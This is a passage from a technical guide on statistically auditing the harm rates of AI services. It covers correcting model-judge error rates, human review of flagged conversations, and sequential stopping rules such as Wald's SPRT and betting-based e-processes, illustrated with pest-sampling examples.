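An auditor can need a correction and still be unable to make a useful one, because r and f are estimates too. Suppose people label 100 harmful conversations and 10,000 harmless ones. The judge catches 90 of the first group and wrongly flags ten of the second. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

(Var(measured rate) + θ² × Var(r) + (1 − θ)² × Var(f)) / (r − f)²

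For a sample of 105,000, this gives an estimate of 500 harmful conversations a week, with a 95% margin of about 7,200 either way. Uncertainty about f contributes 91% of the variance, the sample 9%, and uncertainty about r almost nothing. Having the judge read all 10 million conversations would reduce the margin only to about 6,900. To reduce it to 250, people would have to check about 7.6 million harmless conversations, whereas they could do the whole audit without the judge by reading 105,000 conversations.

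A corrected rate can be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaced negative results with zero. An auditor who does that should still report the upper end of the interval, or readers will take the zero to mean there were no harms.

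Many surveys treat r and f as exact. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) warned against this mistake in COVID-19 antibody surveys. The AI-reviewer study avoided it by recalculating the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers at random with replacement and drawing new values of r and f from their estimated spread. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. An auditor could redraw whole accounts in the same way, so that the interval also allows for clustering.

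*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the harm-rate threshold α into the flag rate expected at that threshold, f + (r − f) × α, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty in the sample and in r and f. The auditor certifies the system as safe only if the judge's flag rate is below the result. At the invented service, a test with a 5% risk of certifying a harm rate at the action threshold would allow at most 52 flags in 105,000 conversations. A service with no harm would produce about 105 flags, all of them false, so it would almost never pass. One of the paper's illustrations uses a failure threshold of 25%, where a false positive rate of 0.1% would be negligible.

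When people can label only a fixed number of conversations, they may do better to estimate the harm rate directly than to measure the judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a condition for when the judge is worth using. If the human-labelled conversations are a random sample, it simplifies for rare harms to roughly

f < θ × r × (2r − 1)

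With a recall of 90% and a harm rate of 1 in 20,000, f must be below about 1 in 28,000. In a test of predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, none of the seven model judges was accurate enough to meet the condition.

### Having people check the flags

The auditor doesn't need to know f if a reviewer checks every flag and counts only confirmed harms. The judge still misses a tenth of the harms, so the auditor raises the sample from 105,000 outputs to about 117,000. The judge flags about 120 of these, which the reviewer can read in four hours. Reading the whole original sample would take 3,500 hours. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, acting once six harms are confirmed gives the same 5% error rates as before.

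But the flagged conversations are often the hardest to judge. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of the false flags, that adds about six harms to the count, and the chance of a false alarm at 1 in 40,000 rises from 5% to about 85%. Requiring a second reviewer to agree would lower that chance to about 8% if the two made their mistakes independently, but two people reading the same borderline conversation probably don't.

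Pinterest's figures suggest that reviewers make such mistakes. In one policy area, the GPT-5.4 model's false positive rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless posts in the test. The model's recall was also 8 points lower than the reviewer's. A majority vote among three reviewers lowered the human false positive rate by 1.9 points.

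Reviewers should also not know which conversations the judge flagged. In the catalogue study, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which can make people more likely to agree with it. An auditor can mix flagged and unflagged conversations and hide the judge's verdicts.

### Measuring what the judge misses

To estimate how many harms the judge missed, people have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations, because checking the flagged ones cannot show this. At the invented service, only about 1 in 200,000 unflagged conversations is harmful, so people would need to read 600,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

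A smaller sample leaves recall almost unknown. If people read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find no harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3,000 missed harms a week. The judge catches 450 a week, so recall could be from 13% to 100%. The auditor can also add known harmful conversations to the judge's queue. This provides plenty of examples with little effort, but it only measures recall on harms that people already know how to recognise.

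Sharma and colleagues faced this shortage when they studied conversations with Claude. To check the model's severity labels, a person rated 50 conversations, including extra ones that the model had rated severe. The researchers used a handful of real examples to tune the prompts for detecting signs that users had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. They found no example of a user who had adopted a distorted value judgement. The published rates for these effects therefore depend on a judge whose recall is largely unknown.

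Oversampling severe cases is useful, but the auditor has to weight them back to their share of the traffic. In the earlier example, the high-risk group of 100,000 conversations contains 400 of the week's 500 harmful ones. Suppose the judge behaves differently in the two groups.

| Group | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, 100,000 conversations | 95% | 5% |
| All others, 9.9 million | 50% | 0.05% |
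| Whole service | 86% | 0.1% |

An auditor who measured the judge only in the high-risk group would overestimate f by a factor of fifty and get a negative corrected rate for the service. Dobi and colleagues therefore use the same sampling probabilities and weights for their validation posts as for the main sample. If the main estimate weights posts by views, the estimates of r and f must do so too.

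### Reusing the same human labels

The Rogan-Gladen estimator works even when the validation set contains far more harm than live traffic, as long as r and f are the same in both. Lee and colleagues show that this is not true of the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative. It adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the validation set to the measured rate. Suppose half of the validation conversations are harmful, recall is 90% and f is 0.1%. People then label 50% of the conversations as harmful, and the judge labels 45.05%. Adding the difference of 4.95 percentage points to the invented service's measured rate gives about 5%, a thousand times the true rate.

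Reusing r and f for a different model is riskier, because a judge may assess one model's answers more accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology exam questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The uncorrected estimate put Gemma 13 points behind. Correcting it with one set of human labels for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

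Fiedler recommends measuring r − f separately for each model. In the biology test it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, too far apart for the two models to share a correction. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points. These tests measured correct answers, not harm, but an auditor comparing a service before and after an update could make the same mistake by using one correction for both versions. The auditor needs new human labels after any update that changes how the model writes.

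### Harms that leave no trace in the sample

Harms that a judge misses are still in the log, where a better judge could find them, but other harms are never logged. Suppose a tenth of the invented service's traffic goes unlogged and its harm rate is 1 in 2,000, ten times the rate in the logged traffic. The logged traffic then contains 450 harmful conversations a week and the unlogged traffic 500. Because the auditor can't sample the unlogged traffic, they can only state what share of the total it makes up and how high its harm rate would have to be to change the decision.

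Models that run on a phone or laptop are an extreme case, because users can get answers that no central server records. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the Apple model that outside developers can build into their apps. They had no user logs to sample, so they gave the model fixed sets of questions. One set contained 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist. For 69% of them (95% interval 60% to 77%), the model made up an answer with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. It wrongly declined to answer 0.7% of 150 ordinary control questions.

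The audit also shows that some harms can be invisible even to someone who has the full output. The researchers took 3,019 confident short answers, 2,161 of them wrong. They trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using only 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer, the classifier would pick the right one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

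Asking the model the same question five times worked better. Withholding answers when the five answers disagreed cut confident made-up answers on 76 false-premise questions from 75% to 2.6%, but the app then answered only 28% of factual questions. An auditor with access to the model could use disagreement to decide which answers to fact-check, though a model can repeat the same error five times.

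The study covers one model, and the researchers did not record its exact version. The 69% applies to questions designed to cause the failure, so it does not measure how often ordinary users get made-up answers. The 15 features leave out the meaning of the answer, so a reader who knows the subject could still spot an error. The researchers did not test whether real users believed the answers or came to harm.

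Invisible harms also distort the judge's recall, because the auditor measures it against human labels. If reviewers find 100 harmful conversations and the judge catches 90 of them, recall appears to be 90%. If the reviewers and the judge both missed another 100, recall is really 45%. For false information, the auditor can reduce this problem by giving reviewers reference material or asking specialists, but neither helps much when the harm depends on what the user did afterwards.

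### When reviewers disagree about what counts

In using r and f so far, we have assumed that every conversation has a correct label, but reviewers often disagree on what that label is. The Star (2025) reported that the experts who rated ChatGPT's answers to sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

*DisaBench* (2026), which tested language models for harms to disabled people, shows how much a measured harm rate can depend on how reviewers' disagreements are settled. Reviewers disagreed on 143 of 525 prompt-response pairs. Among the pairs they agreed on, they judged 17.5% harmful. A further reviewer settled the disputes, judging 57 pairs harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. Counting every disputed pair as safe would have given a rate of about 13%, and counting them all as harmful would have given 40%.

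In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), reviewers disagreed most often over whether an answer was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, and rarely confused the two ends of the scale. An auditor who counts only severe harm should therefore get a more stable rate than one who also counts mild harm.

Common measures of agreement can hide these disputes when harm is rare. If two reviewers each flag one conversation in a thousand but never the same one, they agree on 99.8% of conversations but on none of the ones either flagged. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be about zero. But kappa can also be close to zero when reviewers do agree, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) found on tasks where one label dominated. An auditor should report how often reviewers agree on the conversations that at least one of them flagged.

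Detailed written definitions can help make labels more consistent. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that three language models given the same detailed definition agreed unanimously more often than three human annotators did, though the models could still share a mistake.

At Pinterest, the judge's false positives are mostly borderline posts, so a small change in policy can turn many of them into real violations. Suppose the invented service broadens its definition of harm so that a tenth of the 105 false flags now count. The sample then contains about 16 harmful conversations instead of five, and the harm rate rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 6,700, well above break-even. But the break-even rate was based on an average cost of $200 per harm, and the newly included conversations are probably milder. The auditor therefore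 has to recalculate the threshold whenever the definition changes.

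## Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

The fixed plan described earlier has the auditor read 105,000 conversations and act if at least six are harmful. The answer is often clear much sooner. If five of the first 20,000 conversations are harmful, the other 85,000 very likely include a sixth, which would be enough to act. In a sequential test, the auditor weighs the evidence after every conversation and stops once it is strong enough to decide either way.

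The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), in the 1940s, and entomologists have used it since 1952. *Bibliography of Sequential Sampling Plans in Insect Pest Management* (Fowler and Lynch, 1987) lists 70 such plans for pests including spruce budworm and cotton bollworm. Half of the plans are based on the negative binomial distribution.

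### Wald's test step by step

The auditor first chooses two rates and two error levels. For the invented service, let the good rate θ₁ be 1 in 40,000 and the bad rate θ₂ be 1 in 10,000, as in the fixed plan. Let the chance of a false alarm at the good rate (α) and the chance of a missed alarm at the bad rate (β) each be 5%.

After n conversations, y of them harmful, the auditor calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable these results are at the bad rate than at the good one:

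likelihood ratio = (θ₂/θ₁)^y × ((1 − θ₂)/(1 − θ₁))^(n − y)

Each harmful conversation multiplies the ratio by 4, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.999925. The auditor acts if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 19, stops without acting if it falls to β/(1 − α), which is 1/19, and otherwise reads another conversation.

Taking logarithms turns the two limits into parallel straight lines, called stop lines, on a graph of harmful conversations against conversations read:

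- act when y ≥ n/18,500 + 2.12
- stop without acting when y ≤ n/18,500 − 2.12

An auditor can also use the lines as a table.

| Harmful found so far | Act if found within the first | Stop without acting after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 39,300 |
| 1 | never | 57,700 |
| 2 | never | 76,200 |
| 3 | 16,200 | 94,700 |
| 4 | 34,700 | 113,200 |
| 5 | 53,200 | 131,700 |
| 6 | 71,600 | 150,200 |

Two harmful conversations are never enough for the auditor to act, because they raise the ratio to 16 at most. If the auditor finds a third after 12,000 conversations, the ratio is 64 × 0.41, or about 26, and the auditor acts. If the auditor finds no harmful conversations, the audit ends after about 39,300 conversations.

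Wald also gave a formula for the average number of conversations the test needs. It divides the expected final logarithm of the ratio by its average change per conversation. At the good rate, the logarithm ends at −2.94 in 95% of audits and at +2.94 in the other 5%, which averages −2.65. It falls by an average of 0.0000403 per conversation, so the test should take about 66,000 conversations on average. The same calculation gives 42,000 at the bad rate.

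Those are 63% and 40% of the fixed sample. Fowler and Lynch, like Binns and Nyrop, say that an SPRT typically needs 40% to 60% as many observations as an equally reliable fixed plan. When the true rate equals either of the two chosen rates, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

This works only if the labels are right. The judge from the last section wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, so an auditor who counted raw flags instead of confirmed harms would usually act after about 3,000 conversations, even if the service caused no harm.

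### What Wald's formulas leave out

Wald's formulas assume that the ratio exactly equals one of the limits when the test ends. This is nearly true at the lower limit, because each harmless conversation changes the ratio so little. But each harmful conversation multiplies the ratio by four, so it usually overshoots the upper limit of 19. The evidence for acting is then stronger than the auditor required, and took longer to collect.

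*Accuracy of sequential sampling plans based on Wald's sequential probability ratio test* (Fowler, 1983) compared the formulas with simulations and found that overshooting can make them very inaccurate. They generally overstate the chances of error and understate the average sample size. The discrepancy grows as the two rates move further apart, and Fowler warned that the formulas may be inadequate for many plans then used in forestry.

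The invented service's two rates are far apart, so Wald's formulas give figures noticeably different from the true ones. The next table gives figures calculated exactly from the stop lines.

| True harm rate | Fixed plan: chance of no action | SPRT: chance of no action | SPRT: average number read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 39,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | over 99% | 48,000 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 95% | 97% | 68,000 |
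| 1 in 20,000 | 57% | 62% | 97,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5% | 49,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 17,000 |

The SPRT gives a false alarm at the good rate about 3% of the time instead of 5%, and at the bad rate it takes 49,000 conversations instead of 42,000. Some of its advantage at high rates also comes from unfairly comparing it with a fixed plan that never stops early. An auditor following the fixed plan can stop at the sixth harmful conversation, which cuts the average at the bad rate to 59,000. The SPRT saves more at low rates, where the fixed plan always takes all 105,000.

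The auditor can redo the calculation after each group of conversations instead of after every one. According to *Sequential Sampling* (2013), a chapter of an ecology textbook, this loses little efficiency as long as the groups are of reasonable size. An auditor could send a model judge batches of 1,000 conversations and update the ratio after each batch.

### When the true rate lies between the two

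At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the SPRT saves almost no conversations on average. About a third of audits run past 105,000 conversations, and about one in ten run past 200,000. The ratio can stay between the limits for a long time because neither of the rates being tested fits the evidence much better than the other.

*Sequential Sampling* recommends capping the sample at the size a fixed plan would have needed. The auditor must decide in advance what to do at the cap. A sensible default is to use the fixed plan's rule and act if the 105,000 conversations contain at least six harmful ones. The combined plan's error rates differ slightly from those of either part alone, so the auditor should recalculate them.

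The 2-SPRT builds the cap into the test. It adds a third rate between the good and bad ones and runs two one-sided tests at once. The auditor acts if the middle rate fits the evidence much better than the good rate does, and stops without acting if it fits much better than the bad rate does. The stop lines converge instead of running parallel, so sampling must end by the point where they meet.

For the invented service, suppose the middle rate is 1 in 20,000 and the auditor requires a ratio of 20 in either test. The lines meet at about 240,000 conversations, so no audit can last longer. However, a clean sample now has to reach about 60,000 conversations before the auditor can stop, up from 39,300.

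Mulekar, Young and Young (1993) applied the 2-SPRT to the negative binomial distribution in *Testing insect population density relative to critical densities with 2-SPRT* and found the same pattern. The test needed far fewer observations than the SPRT for medium infestations and slightly more for light or heavy ones. They demonstrated it on cotton fleahoppers in Oklahoma. An auditor who expects most weeks to be clean will usually do better with the SPRT and a cap, while the 2-SPRT suits a service whose harm rate is often close to the threshold.

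### Clustered counts

The SPRT for single conversations assumes that harms are independent. This is nearly true if auditors draw conversations at random from the whole week, but not if they draw whole accounts, and stopping early makes that problem worse.

Suppose again that all harm comes from bad accounts that give harmful answers in a fifth of their 20 weekly conversations. At the bad rate of 1 in 10,000, one account in 2,000 is bad. An auditor who reads whole accounts reaches the first stopping point after about 1,960 accounts. There is a 37% chance that none of those is bad, so more than 37% of audits fail to raise the alarm. Under the same conditions, the fixed plan missed 27%, because the auditor kept reading past that point.

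Entomologists, who usually count all the insects on a plant or leaf, build the clustering into the test. With the negative binomial distribution, a unit with x insects adds

x × ln[μ₂(k + μ₁) / (μ₁(k + μ₂))] − k × ln[(k + μ₂)/(k + μ₁)]

to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the low and high average counts per unit and k is the clustering parameter. *Sequential Sampling* works through an example with green peach aphids on sugar beet, in which the ecologist wants to distinguish 10 aphids per leaf from 20, k is 0.8 and both errors are 5%. The stop lines are 13.9n + 78 and 13.9n − 78. The first eight leaves have 20, 19, 39, 10, 15, 48, 45 and 41 aphids, and the running total crosses the upper line at the seventh leaf, with 196.

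If aphids were independent, the lines would be only about 4 aphids above and below their midline instead of 78, and the ecologist would have decided to spray after finding 20 aphids on the first leaf. Clustering makes each additional aphid on a leaf much weaker evidence, because one crowded leaf is little help in predicting the count on the next.

The width of the band depends heavily on k in this example. If the ecologist assumed a k of 1.6 when the true value was 0.8, the lines would be 41 aphids from the middle instead of 78, and by Wald's formulas the chance of each error would rise from 5% to about 17%. Assuming a k of 0.4 would nearly double the width, so the ecologist would make fewer errors but check many more leaves.

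The test also requires k to be the same at every density, but k often varies. Binns and Nyrop think this is no reason to reject the SPRT outright, because sometimes even rather large changes in k hardly affect the chance of error or the average sample size. They recommend checking the effect, by simulation if necessary. An auditor could simulate the plan with the lowest and highest plausible values of k, and use it only if the error rates are acceptable at both.

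### Iwao's stop lines

Iwao, whose relation between crowding and density appeared earlier, proposed a method that doesn't need k or a second rate. The sampler puts a confidence interval around the threshold and stops when the running total leaves it:

limits = nμ₀ ± z × √(n × variance at μ₀)

where μ₀ is the threshold and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The variance can come from Taylor's power law. In another aphid example from *Sequential Sampling*, the threshold is 5 aphids per plant and the expected variance there is 42.5. With 90% limits, the grower who has checked 10 plants stops if the total is below about 16 or above about 84. After 60 plants, the limits are about 217 and 383.

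However, the 90% applies only to a single check at a sample size chosen beforehand. If a grower compares the total with the limits after every plant, the total has many chances to cross one of them by luck. Binns and Nyrop warn that the real error rates can differ considerably from the stated ones.

For rare harms, the distortion starts almost immediately. If the invented service's threshold is 1 in 20,000 and the auditor uses Iwao's method with 95% limits, a single harmful conversation among the first 3,500 crosses the upper limit. If the true rate is exactly at the threshold, this happens in 16% of audits, although a 95% interval should put only 2.5% of results above its upper limit. The formula treats the total as roughly bell-shaped, but here the total is nearly always 0 or 1. Iwao's method is easy to set up for common pests, but the SPRT is a better choice for rare harms.

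### Deciding and measuring

All these tests classify a rate as high or low. Measuring the rate takes a different stopping rule and usually a much larger sample. The sampler chooses a precision D, the standard error divided by the mean, and continues until the estimate is that precise. The entomologists Kuno and Green proposed stop lines for this around 1970. Kuno's uses a quadratic curve fitted to earlier variances and means, and Green's uses Taylor's power law, with parameters a and b:

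log(total count) = log(D²/a)/(b − 2) + ((b − 1)/(b − 2)) × log(n)

In an example with shore snails in *Sequential Sampling*, reaching a precision of 15% took 28 samples where the snails averaged 4.8 per sample and 53 where they averaged 1.2.

If harms are independent, a and b are both 1, and Green's rule is to stop when the total count reaches 1/D². An auditor who wants a standard error of 25% has to find 16 harmful conversations, and one who wants 10% has to find 100. If 1 in 20,000 conversations is harmful, that takes about 320,000 and 2 million conversations respectively. The SPRT needs an average of 97,000 at that rate, which is close to its worst case. If the service had no harmful conversations, an auditor following Green's rule would never stop.

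An auditor who needs only a decision shouldn't spend extra samples on measuring the rate, but shouldn't publish a rate calculated from the SPRT's final count either. When the true rate is the bad rate of 1 in 10,000, 22% of audits stop at the third harmful conversation within the first 16,200 sampled. Dividing three by the number sampled then gives a rate of at least 1 in 5,400, nearly twice the true rate. *Sequential Sampling* notes that statisticians disagree about how to estimate from such samples, and suggests using the ordinary formulas as if stopping early caused no bias. That may be adequate for sampling snails, but it is bad advice for these audits. If the auditor needs a rate after an alarm, a fresh random sample of fixed size gives an unbiased estimate.

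### Covering the whole week

A grower who starts at one corner of a field and stops early has sampled only that corner. Similarly, an auditor who reads Monday's log first could stop before reading anything from the weekend. Shuffling the whole week's log first prevents this, but the auditor then has to wait until the week is over to start.

Variable-intensity sampling guarantees coverage by visiting every part of the field and changing only how much the sampler takes from each. Binns and Nyrop describe the steps:

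1. The sampler fixes the number of sites and the most units to check at each.
2. At the first site, the sampler checks that maximum and estimates the average density.
3. If the estimate is close to the threshold, within a set confidence interval, the sampler checks the maximum at the next site too.
4. If it is outside the interval, the sampler checks only enough for the confidence limit of the overall estimate to reach the threshold.
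5. The sampler updates the estimate after each site and continues until they have visited all of them.

Suppose the auditor treats each day of the week as a site, reads at most 15,000 conversations from each, and sets a threshold of 1 in 20,000. Ruling out a rate at the threshold takes 60,000 clean conversations, so the auditor reads 15,000 a day from Monday to Thursday. If those days are clean, a small sample is enough from Friday to Sunday, mainly to catch a sudden change. For common harms, the auditor could cut back after the first day.

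Binns and Nyrop think growers should use the method more widely, although it is harder to carry out than the others. The sampler has to recalculate the sample size at each site, which often required a programmable calculator in 1992 but is no obstacle for an auditor with a computer. The method spreads the sample over parts chosen beforehand, while the section on hotspots covers searches that move towards the parts where harm turns up.

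### A faster test with more false alarms

An SPRT needs two rates, even if the auditor only wants to know whether the rate is above one threshold. Rincon and colleagues avoid this by updating a prior belief, as described earlier, and stopping when the probability that a population's rate is above the threshold is high or low enough. If the budget runs out first, the sampler can still apply the earlier loss rule to the current probability.

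They tested the method on simulated counts of the tomato leafminer, a moth whose larvae damage tomato plants, with a threshold of 9 larvae per plant. They ran 1,000 simulations for each population mean, from 1 to 13 larvae per plant. The SPRT compared 8 larvae per plant with 10 and had nominal error rates of 10%. The Bayesian test stopped when the probability of being above the threshold fell below 1% or rose above 99%, because preliminary results suggested that these limits gave it similar power.

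| | SPRT | Bayesian, starting at 50% | Bayesian, starting belief leans the right way | Bayesian, starting belief leans the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants checked on average | 13.9 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| False alarms | 1.2% | 16% | 10% | 24% |
| Missed alarms | 12% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 9.3% |

With a neutral prior, the Bayesian test needed 60% fewer plants. It missed a quarter as many warranted alarms but raised thirteen times as many false ones. Rincon and colleagues accept this trade-off because failing to spray a real infestation usually costs a grower more than spraying unnecessarily.

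The advantage on missed alarms is probably smaller than it looks, because the missed-alarm rate is an average over populations of 9 to 13 larvae, and 9 is exactly the threshold. An SPRT that compares 8 with 10 should miss about half the alarms at 9, about 10% at 10 and almost none above that. Across the five densities, these rates average 12%, which matches the reported result. Most of the SPRT's missed alarms therefore seem to come from populations of 9, where spraying and not spraying cost about the same.

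The false alarms are harder to justify, because the test tends to recommend spraying when the population is up to about 30% below the threshold. Tightening the limits to 0.05% and 99.95% nearly doubled the number of plants sampled and reduced missed alarms to 1.2%, but false alarms stayed at 16%.

Rincon and colleagues attribute this to the skewed distribution of counts, in which the most likely value differs from the mean. The formula may also contribute. After each plant, it carries forward the probability that the population is above 9, but again treats all densities above 9 as equally plausible, so the counts from earlier plants never rule out a density of 50. Checking several plants at a time reduces the problem, because the formula then uses their counts together.

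The choice between the tests also depends on how often the service's harm rate is above the threshold. In the earlier loss example, a missed alarm added $120,000 and a false alarm $60,000. If the table's error rates are accurate, the Bayesian test with a neutral start would cost less than the SPRT only if the harm rate were above the threshold in at least 45% of audits. If it were above the threshold in 10% of audits, errors would cost about $9,000 per audit with the Bayesian test and $2,100 with the SPRT. Few services would be above their threshold nearly half the time, so the SPRT seems the better choice unless each observation is very expensive.

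The other two trials give less reason to switch. For moths caught in groups of traps, the Bayesian test with a neutral start took about as many rounds of trapping as the SPRT (an average of 3.23 against 3.24) but made more mistakes overall (17% against 11%). Most of the difference in mistakes came from the smallest groups, which had five traps.

For the rare species in the earlier example, the Bayesian test took an average of 2.4 rounds of five samples, or 12 samples, compared with 30 for the fixed plan. But simply checking five at a time and stopping at the first find would also take 2.4 rounds. If the species was absent, the Bayesian test with a neutral start needed all 30 samples.

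### Why an auditor can't keep checking a p-value

Many auditors will know p-values better than likelihood ratios. The p-value is the probability of finding at least as many harmful conversations as the auditor did if the true rate is 1 in 40,000. An auditor who reads a sample of fixed size and acts if the p-value is below 5% will raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time, but one who keeps recalculating it while reading and acts the first time it drops below 5% will do so much more often.

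Each false-alarm limit in the earlier table of acceptance numbers, such as one harmful conversation within 2,100 or two within 14,200, carries a 5% risk of a false alarm when used alone. An auditor who reads up to 105,000 conversations and acts as soon as the count reaches any of these limits has a 16% risk. If the auditor never stopped reading, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

### Betting against the service

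Statisticians fix this with a method that resembles gambling. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and, before reading each conversation, bets that it will be harmful. The odds are set so that the bets are fair if the harm rate is 1 in 40,000 and lose money on average if it is lower. If the auditor's wealth, which is called an e-process, still grows large, the harm rate is probably higher than 1 in 40,000.

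Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often luck alone can make the auditor rich:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α at 5%, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20 if the rate is really 1 in 40,000 or lower. If the chance were higher, say 1 in 10, a gambler could stop on reaching $20 and average at least $2 from a $1 stake, which is impossible with fair or losing bets. Unlike the p-value's guarantee, this limit holds however often the auditor checks. The auditor can therefore look at the wealth after every conversation, stop at any time, or extend the audit after seeing the results, without raising that chance above 5%.

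Wald's likelihood ratio is itself an e-process. If the harm rate is 1 in 40,000, each conversation multiplies the ratio by 4 with probability 0.000025 and by 0.999925 otherwise, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. Acting at a ratio of 20 therefore guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5%, while Wald's threshold of 19 gives only an approximate limit. A second bet, against a rate of 1 in 10,000 or more, gives the same guarantee for missed alarms. It lets the auditor stop after about 40,000 clean conversations, slightly more than the 39,300 needed under Wald's approximate limits.

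In the betting view, the auditor can change the size of each bet based on earlier results, so doesn't have to name a bad rate in advance. But the odds of every bet must be fair given those results. When an auditor reads a bad account from start to finish, the first harmful conversation makes the next one far more likely than 1 in 40,000, and the guarantee fails. The auditor can avoid this by drawing conversations at random or by making one bet per account.

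### Sequential audits of AI systems

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) brought this method to audits of AI models. The auditor wants to know whether a model treats two groups differently on average, for instance in predicting who will default on a loan. Each round, the auditor sees one prediction from each group, Ŷ₀ and Ŷ₁, and updates the wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(Ŷ₀ − Ŷ₁))

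The stake λ depends only on earlier rounds. If the groups have the same average, the wealth isn't expected to grow. If they differ, an algorithm learns which way to bet, and the wealth grows exponentially. The auditor declares the model unfair when the wealth reaches 1/α.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with two ways of repeating an ordinary test on batches of loan and census data. The first applied the same significance level to every batch. In the few cases where it stopped sooner than betting, it wrongly flagged fair models as unfair more than half the time. The second applied a stricter level to each new batch, which kept false alarms down but usually took longer than betting. The researchers graph the savings but give no overall figure, and they didn't compare betting with other sequential tests such as the SPRT.

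An auditor may allow a small difference ε between the groups. The auditor then splits the $1 between two games, one for each direction of the difference, and acts if the money in either game grows to 2/α times its starting stake. The upper bound on the average time to detect a true difference Δ is roughly proportional to 1/(Δ − ε)², so halving the gap between Δ and ε roughly quadruples the bound.

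The method also works on samples that overrepresent some cases, using weights like those for high-risk conversations, but the largest weight limits how much the auditor can bet. In the earlier design that took 19,900 of 20,000 conversations from the high-risk group, each low-risk conversation would have a weight of 198, compared with 1 if the sample matched the traffic. The auditor would have to shrink every bet to about 1/400 of its normal size.

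Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, directly measured how much sampling early stopping saves. Their test takes the best explanation of the data in which the gap between groups exceeds a tolerance and compares it with the best one in which the gap doesn't. It uses Wald's limits for a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% missed alarm rate. Those limits no longer guarantee the error rates because the test picks both explanations after seeing the data, and the researchers don't claim that they do.

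They audited small neural networks that predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000. They tolerated a gap of up to 5 percentage points between men and women, measured in two ways. One measure compared how often the model predicted a high income for each sex. The other, called equal opportunity, made the same comparison only among people who actually earned over $50,000. They ran each audit 20 times, checking up to 4,000 people each time. The table gives the results for an auditor who sees only the model's yes-or-no predictions.

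| Data and measure | True gaps for the two models, in points | Average number checked | Correct | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, all people | 17.2 and 17.1 | 191 and 215 | 100% and 100% | none |
| California, all people | 9.2 and 8.9 | 2,349 and 2,412 | 75% and 70% | 25% and 30% |
| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 and 0.9 | 2,711 and 1,257 | 70% and 90% | 30% and none |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 and 8.2 | 2,751 and 2,492 | 20% and 30% | 80% and 70% |

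When the gap was more than three times the tolerance, the sequential test saved about 95% of the 4,000 checks and was always right. When the gap was close to the tolerance, it saved far less and often reached no conclusion. Its only wrong decisions were in two of the 20 audits of the California model with a gap of 0.9 points.

A fixed audit that used the whole budget was right in 95% to 100% of runs, including all those in the bottom row. That row exaggerates its advantage because the Adult data contained only 3,362 people with high incomes, and the fixed audit checked all of them, the same people the researchers had used to define the correct answer. The inconclusive sequential audits also ended up checking everyone, so the auditor could have calculated the gap directly. A sequential plan for a small, complete log should include that calculation as its last step.

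Giving the auditor access to the model's raw internal scores, called logits, shortened some audits. On the California data, the average number of checks fell from 2,349 to 708 for one model and from 2,412 to 691 for the other. With the equal opportunity measure, however, using logits made the California audits longer and often left them inconclusive. An audit of logits also tests something different, since two groups can have different average scores but receive the same share of positive predictions.

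Neither study tested rare harms. The gaps in Pitsiorlas and colleagues' audits were mostly several percentage points, hundreds of times the rates that matter at the invented service. Chugg and colleagues' basic betting rule also limits the stake to half the current wealth. If an auditor used it to compare harmful outputs in two groups, each harmful output could raise the wealth by at most 50%, so reaching $20 would take at least eight. Wald's ratio can reach 20 with three because the auditor designed it for rare harms, and each harmful output multiplies it by four.

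## Repeating the audit and acting on alarms

The sections so far consider a single audit. In practice, auditors repeat the audit, often every week, while users, prompts and model versions change between audits. Repetition makes a lasting problem easier to detect, but it also makes at least one false alarm more likely.

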